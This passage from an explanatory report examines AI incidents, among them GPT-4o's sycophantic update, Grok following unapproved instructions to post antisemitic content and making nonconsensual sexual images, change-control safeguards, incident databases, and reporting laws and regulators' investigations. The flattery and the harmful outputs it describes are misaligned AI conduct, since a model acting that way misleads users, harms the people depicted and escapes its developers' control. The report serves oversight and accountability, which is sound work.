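The expert testers who sensed a problem did so without relying on clicks. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but nobody had specifically asked the testers to look for it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet turned that work into a launch test.

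OpenAI gave more weight to trial users' reactions than to its testers' unease, which they could not measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model with goals so clearly different from those the company wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but the rule had little effect because no launch test measured whether the model followed it.

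OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) criticised that post as thin but welcomed the longer one that followed, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

In the longer post, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It planned tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce small changes too and describe their known limits.

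### A procedure for changing a live system

These failures point to five controls: review by a second person, repeated tests, a small first rollout, alarms, and a rollback that is ready before the change goes live.

The reviewer should see every change that can affect an answer, including changes to code, settings and the material that the chatbot reads, and should have the power to refuse it. In February and May 2025, single employees seem to have been able to change what Grok told the public. Review can still fail, because several people can overlook the same mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared at every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful. Several human and automated reviews missed the bug, and the company took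 more than a week to find the cause.

Tests should therefore cover the whole product as users will get it. Anthropic's staff missed the bug partly because other experiments hid it in the versions they were using. The developer should run the old and new versions on the same conversations, including those that caused earlier scandals, and compare the answers. For Grok, these must include threads full of hateful posts. If the new version does worse, ablation can show which line is responsible. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

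A small first rollout limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. The expected number of bad replies is

bad replies = fault rate × requests per hour × share of users × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 requests an hour and a change makes one reply in 1,000 hateful. If everyone gets the change for 16 hours, the chatbot will post about 1,600 hateful replies. If only 1 per cent of users get it, the chatbot will post about one an hour. There is a 95 per cent chance of at least one within three hours, so a developer who is checking the replies could stop the change after about three hateful ones. A small rollout also makes a pile-on harder, because most people who try to reproduce a shocking screenshot will get the old version.

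OpenAI's trial shows that a small rollout fails if the developer measures the wrong thing. Some faults appear only over time, so the developer should leave a change with the first group for a while before widening access. Anthropic calls this a soak period and has promised to use one for changes that might make Claude Code less capable.

Alarms have to distinguish a fault from ordinary variation. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 replies every hour with a classifier that normally flags ten of them as possibly hateful. If the alarm is set to sound at 20 flags, chance alone will set it off in about one hour in 290, or once every 12 days. If a bad change triples the rate, the alarm will sound within the hour about 98 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms.

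Grok's failure should have been easy for a monitoring system to catch, because the chatbot repeated one antisemitic phrase more than 100 times in an hour, according to the letter of 21 July. Subtler faults are harder to detect. Anthropic said the first complaints about Claude Code were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. An alarm also needs to reach somebody who is allowed to switch the chatbot off, even at night, without first finding the cause.

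To be able to roll back a change, the developer has to save the model, prompt, code and settings together. Then it can restore the last good combination even if it does not know which part failed. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to, but took about a day to roll back to avoid causing new problems. Its emergency edit to the system prompt the night before was sensible, but was also another change to a live system. xAI could have restored Monday evening's software on Tuesday morning if it had kept a reliable record of the overnight changes.

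A rollback does not undo everything. House members complained in their letter that many of Grok's posts were still online. The scandal also affected the next model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke. xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

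It is not clear how far xAI has adopted these controls. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, commits the company to a full assessment of large-scale risks at least once a year. The company "may" also run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update, a serious incident or a new use that materially raises the risk. These examples don't include an edited system prompt, although a general provision for changes in risk could cover one.

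Grok continued to produce hateful output in 2026. In March, X was urgently investigating new racist posts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), and in August Grok repeated inflammatory statements from users' profiles. Users prompted the posts in both cases, so these incidents are not clear evidence of another uncontrolled change. They show that developers who control changes still need to test how a system responds to hostile users.

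### Harmful speech or weak control

People disagree about what kind of failure the July posts were, and some saw the hatred itself as the main problem. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, compared Grok with Tay in NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*. She argued that technology alone cannot solve hate speech, and that companies also need policies and extensive human oversight. The Anti-Defamation League asked developers to employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language. Such experts could have explained the phrase about surnames to xAI's testers, who would not have found it in a list of slurs.

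80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risks, considers the speech harmful but is more worried about "insufficient control, insufficient caution". In its video on the incident, it argues that the agents companies are now building, which take actions by themselves, could be just as vulnerable to an accidental change of instructions or to manipulation by strangers. On this view, it was lucky that the failure was so visible, because a wrong instruction to an agent might cause a harmful action that nobody notices.

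Other critics think the danger is that owners have too much control. Platformer argues that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to, and expects future manipulation to be subtler than the "white genocide" answers. Days after the July posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Jewish Democrats in the House then asked whether Musk could alter the military's version of Grok on his own.

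In both Grok incidents, the chatbot followed its instructions, including some that xAI says it never approved or had stopped using. This suggests that xAI had poor control over its staff and code, which ordinary software engineering could improve. It is weaker evidence that Grok had goals xAI could not change. The GPT-4o case is better evidence of that deeper problem, because OpenAI tried to train a helpful model and got one that violated OpenAI's written principles. Even so, OpenAI was able to detect the fault within days and restore the earlier version.

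How a company diagnoses a failure affects what it repairs. An output filter might have blocked most of Grok's antisemitic posts, but it would not have detected that the wrong instructions were running. Better change control would have removed those instructions sooner, but users could still have provoked Grok through other weaknesses. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Intercept that such incidents were "warning sirens". He asked how people could trust chatbots in healthcare or the courts if the chatbots could not hold basic conversations on social media without amplifying hate.

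## Recording incidents and enforcing responsibility

After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the public learned about the old instructions only because xAI chose to explain them, and outsiders had no way to check its account. After a plane crash, by contrast, US law requires the airline to report the accident, and government investigators examine the wreckage and flight records and publish what they find.

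### The aviation model

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database partly on this system. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board's database covers both, with details of the flight, weather and aircraft, and investigators' findings on technical and human causes. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor gives these records part of the credit, along with decades of better safety systems and training, but the figure doesn't show how much the records contributed.

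The other model was a public list of software vulnerabilities, which then had 141,076 entries. Each vulnerability has a number, so companies and researchers know they are discussing the same fault. The AI Incident Database likewise gathers all reports of one event under one number. A company planning to add automatic translation to a social network can search the database and find a case where software turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. The company may not be able to prevent every such mistake, but it can tell readers that a machine translated the text.

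The AI database numbers incidents and lets people search them, but it has no investigators like aviation's. Its editors rely mostly on news articles and cannot inspect a system, demand a company's records or make anyone answer questions. An air accident investigator can compare the crew's account with the flight recorder, whereas an editor usually has only users' screenshots and whatever the company has said. This is one reason nobody outside Microsoft can establish how much Tay learned from its users.

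Most AI incidents are not documented as thoroughly as the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car, in 2018. It was a road accident, so public bodies investigated it and published detailed reports. Richards and colleagues cite a later study that used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

### How rarely companies answer

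Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to fill this gap by marking any report that contains a response. They define a response as a public, official statement from an organisation that allegedly built or operated the system. The statement must at least acknowledge the incident directly.

When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had marked 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses. The researchers read all the reports on those 48 incidents and decided only five of the 163 met the definition. Most of the rest described how victims, parents or lawmakers had reacted. Others quoted a company replying to a journalist or regulator, often by blaming somebody else. For instance, after a model for predicting sepsis made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could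 adjust it themselves.

The five official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and Google's statement about Gemini's historical pictures. None contained enough technical detail for another developer to learn much, and no company seems to have sent its response to the database. Richards and colleagues also criticise Microsoft's post for calling Twitter the "logical place" to test Tay on a massive group of users. They argue that the post made a very large jump sound natural by presenting it as testing on gradually larger groups, which few people object to.

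The count covers only what editors had found and marked by March 2025. OpenAI's account of its flattering update and xAI's explanation of the July posts came later and were more detailed than Microsoft's post, but OpenAI and xAI still decided for themselves what to disclose.

### Why a known company did not mean more accountability

Incidents were less likely than average to have a marked response when the same organisation had built and operated the system, even though it was clear whom to ask. Such incidents made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the operator made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic faked images, video or audio of real people. After pupils at a New Jersey school circulated faked sexual images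 of female classmates, parents organised meetings, police investigated, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

The first difference could be due to chance, since it amounts to about 16 incidents instead of the expected 22. The second is too large for that. But nearly all the marked responses came from people other than the company responsible, so the percentages mainly reflect how strongly the public demanded action. People may have demanded more action over deepfakes because there was no company to pursue.

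Individual cases are better evidence about companies. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies engaged seriously when a regulator with relevant powers pressed them, and superficially or not at all when users had no such support. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident, which no regulation covered, with a blog post. In a later case where its AI harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month. Public bodies may need pressure too. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that naming a company achieves little unless somebody can make it act.

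Responsibility is even less clear when one business builds a chatbot on another's language model. The researchers found no response from a large developer in any such incident.

### What happens after an incident

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) counted reported responses to AI incidents by anyone, including courts, regulators and customers. They used 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from a similar archive called AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, or 9,705 in total. The archives overlap, so the total is not the number of separate incidents.

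Each entry was one news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions taken in response and assigned each entry up to five of 32 labels. It found no response in 2,803 articles. A formatting error removed nine more, which left 6,893 classified entries.

Of the 32 labels, 23 came from an earlier list of ways to reduce AI risk, such as staged release and monitoring after launch. The researchers added the other nine for responses that the list had omitted or not listed separately. The table groups these nine and gives the lowest and highest share among the three archives.

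| Added response | Example | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | Microsoft investigated the exposure of internal data by its AI researchers | 30–43% |
| Training and support | Character.AI hired safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide | 11–17% |
| Restricting a system or its use | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order | 20–25% |
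| Action by courts, police or regulators | A US judge fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases ChatGPT had invented | 34–45% |
| Payments and limits on sales | Several companies stopped selling facial recognition to police | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | A company says it obeyed the law and declines to remove a system | 3–4% |

Staged release and monitoring after launch were not among the five most common responses in the AIAAIC archive. The fifth applied to 21 per cent of classified entries, so each of these applied to at most that share. Both usually take place inside a company, so press reports probably undercount them.

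The low figure for denial is also unreliable. The press reports explicit denials but rarely reports that a company stayed silent. People also disagree about what counts as denial. When two people checked a sample of 300 entries, both saw denial in 20 of them, and only one saw it in another 22. One entry in the full collection got this label because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." The labels are good enough to show that legal action is much more common in press reports than denial, but too rough for finer comparisons.

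Popchanovska and colleagues warn that a report of a response does not show that the response worked. Articles often describe promises the same way as completed actions, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had kept the promises. In January 2023, the technology site CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles after more than half of its AI-written articles had needed corrections, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

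Air Canada's response shows why the type of action matters. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline promised to update the chatbot but refused to refund him, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. If a database recorded only the promised update, the airline would appear to have dealt with the problem, even though the passenger still had no refund.

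### Why the counts cannot show progress

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that editors record

Suppose people use chatbots three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and editors become twice as likely to record a failure. The database will then show three times as many incidents, even though each use is safer. If journalists lose interest instead, the count may fall while the systems get worse.

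The share of incidents that editors record changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and the AI Incident Database takes almost all its reports from English-language media. Unequal scores, like those that underestimated Black patients' needs, produce no screenshots and are especially likely to go unrecorded. A handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports. One told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The archives also differ from one another. Using a model, Popchanovska and colleagues found no company response in 5 per cent of the articles from the AI Incident Database and 35 per cent of those from the OECD's monitor. Most of that gap probably comes from how the archives choose articles, since companies are unlikely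 to behave so differently depending on who files the article.

To find out whether failures are becoming rarer, someone would have to run the same test on successive versions of a system, or count both its uses and every failure of a certain kind. A legal duty to report could supply those counts. The number of reports would probably rise at first even if safety improved, because companies would disclose failures they had previously kept to themselves.

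### Which failures the law requires companies to report

Racial discrimination in hiring is illegal in the EU and the United States whether or not an employer uses software. But few laws require a company to tell anyone when it discovers that its software has discriminated.

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duty to report incidents. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and policing, must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as a hiring tool unlawfully rejecting Black applicants. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so the reporting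 duty will cover few systems before then.

A separate part of the Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. One offensive reply would probably not count as a serious incident, but a stream of replies that broke hate speech laws might.

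California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases in which a developer loses control of a model or the model deceives it, but it would not have required a report of Grok's praise of Hitler.

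New York City requires an audit instead of an incident report. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary. For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

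If a tool selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 18 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination lawsuit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, the main issue in the Workday case. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

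Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to requiring companies to report racist decisions. Companies using AI for important decisions about jobs, loans or housing would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and report any they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new version, which starts on 1 January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people when software has influenced a decision, explain refusals and offer human review. Rejected applicants may learn enough to complain, but companies will not have to report discrimination themselves.

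| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Would a racist decision trigger it? | Would a hateful chatbot reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Yes, if it broke laws protecting fundamental rights | Not for an ordinary chatbot |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | In force | Possibly, if the model caused a serious breach | Only in an extreme case |
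| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | No report, but the yearly audit may reveal a pattern | No |
| Colorado's replacement law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No report, but the person gets an explanation | No |

So in December 2026 none of these laws clearly required a company to report either kind of failure. Regulators could still act under other laws, and British and EU regulators had been doing so since January 2026 over images made with Grok.

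### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual situations. Some of the pictures showed children. Users only had to reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok posted the result publicly, where the person pictured could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The figure for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it about 20 per cent too high or too low. The group did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images were real people's photographs altered without consent.

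On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but left the feature available to anyone willing to pay. Less than a week later, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented.

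Any tester told to misuse an image editor would probably have tried such requests. xAI had already seen users abuse Grok's other features in 2025, so it had good reason to run that test before launch.

### The British investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January to determine whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected users from it, and whether it did the same for risks to children. Because the case concerns X's precautions, Ofcom does not have to rule on every image. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

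Ofcom called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an article by the law firm CMS. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation.

Ofcom has some powers that the editors of incident databases lack. It sent X legally binding requests for information. It also planned to test X and the version of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such tests let regulators check a company's claims about its safeguards without relying on screenshots.

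Ofcom's powers still have a large gap. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another, but many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom could pursue a picture the model made on X, but not the same picture made on the separate service.

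The procedure is also slow. Ofcom has to collect evidence, issue a provisional decision if it thinks X broke the law, and consider X's reply before it makes a final decision. These steps protect companies from hasty or mistaken penalties, but they take so long that the company has usually changed the product well before the case ends. On 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom said it was moving on to deciding whether X had met its duties.

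Ofcom also narrowed the case that day to illegal content and to how X handles reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's tests had found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. The company changed its systems in response, without being fined, and Ofcom decided to monitor the age checks instead of pursuing them in the investigation.

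The same announcement dealt with hate speech. X had agreed targets with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly, and its first quarterly figures met them. But The News International reports that Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed such material. A platform can review every report on time and still make wrong decisions. To measure that, an independent reviewer would have to recheck a sample of X's decisions. The duties on illegal content also do not cover racist posts that are legal in Britain.

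### The European investigation and the new ban

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X did this before it added Grok's features. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The act sets no deadline for a decision.

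When the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, it also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and general-purpose tools whose suppliers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The second category matters most for a product like Grok, which people also use for harmless pictures, and its effect will depend largely on what regulators and courts accept as reasonable. A supplier could prepare by having testers try to obtain such images and recording the results. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, almost a year after the sexual images began to spread on X.
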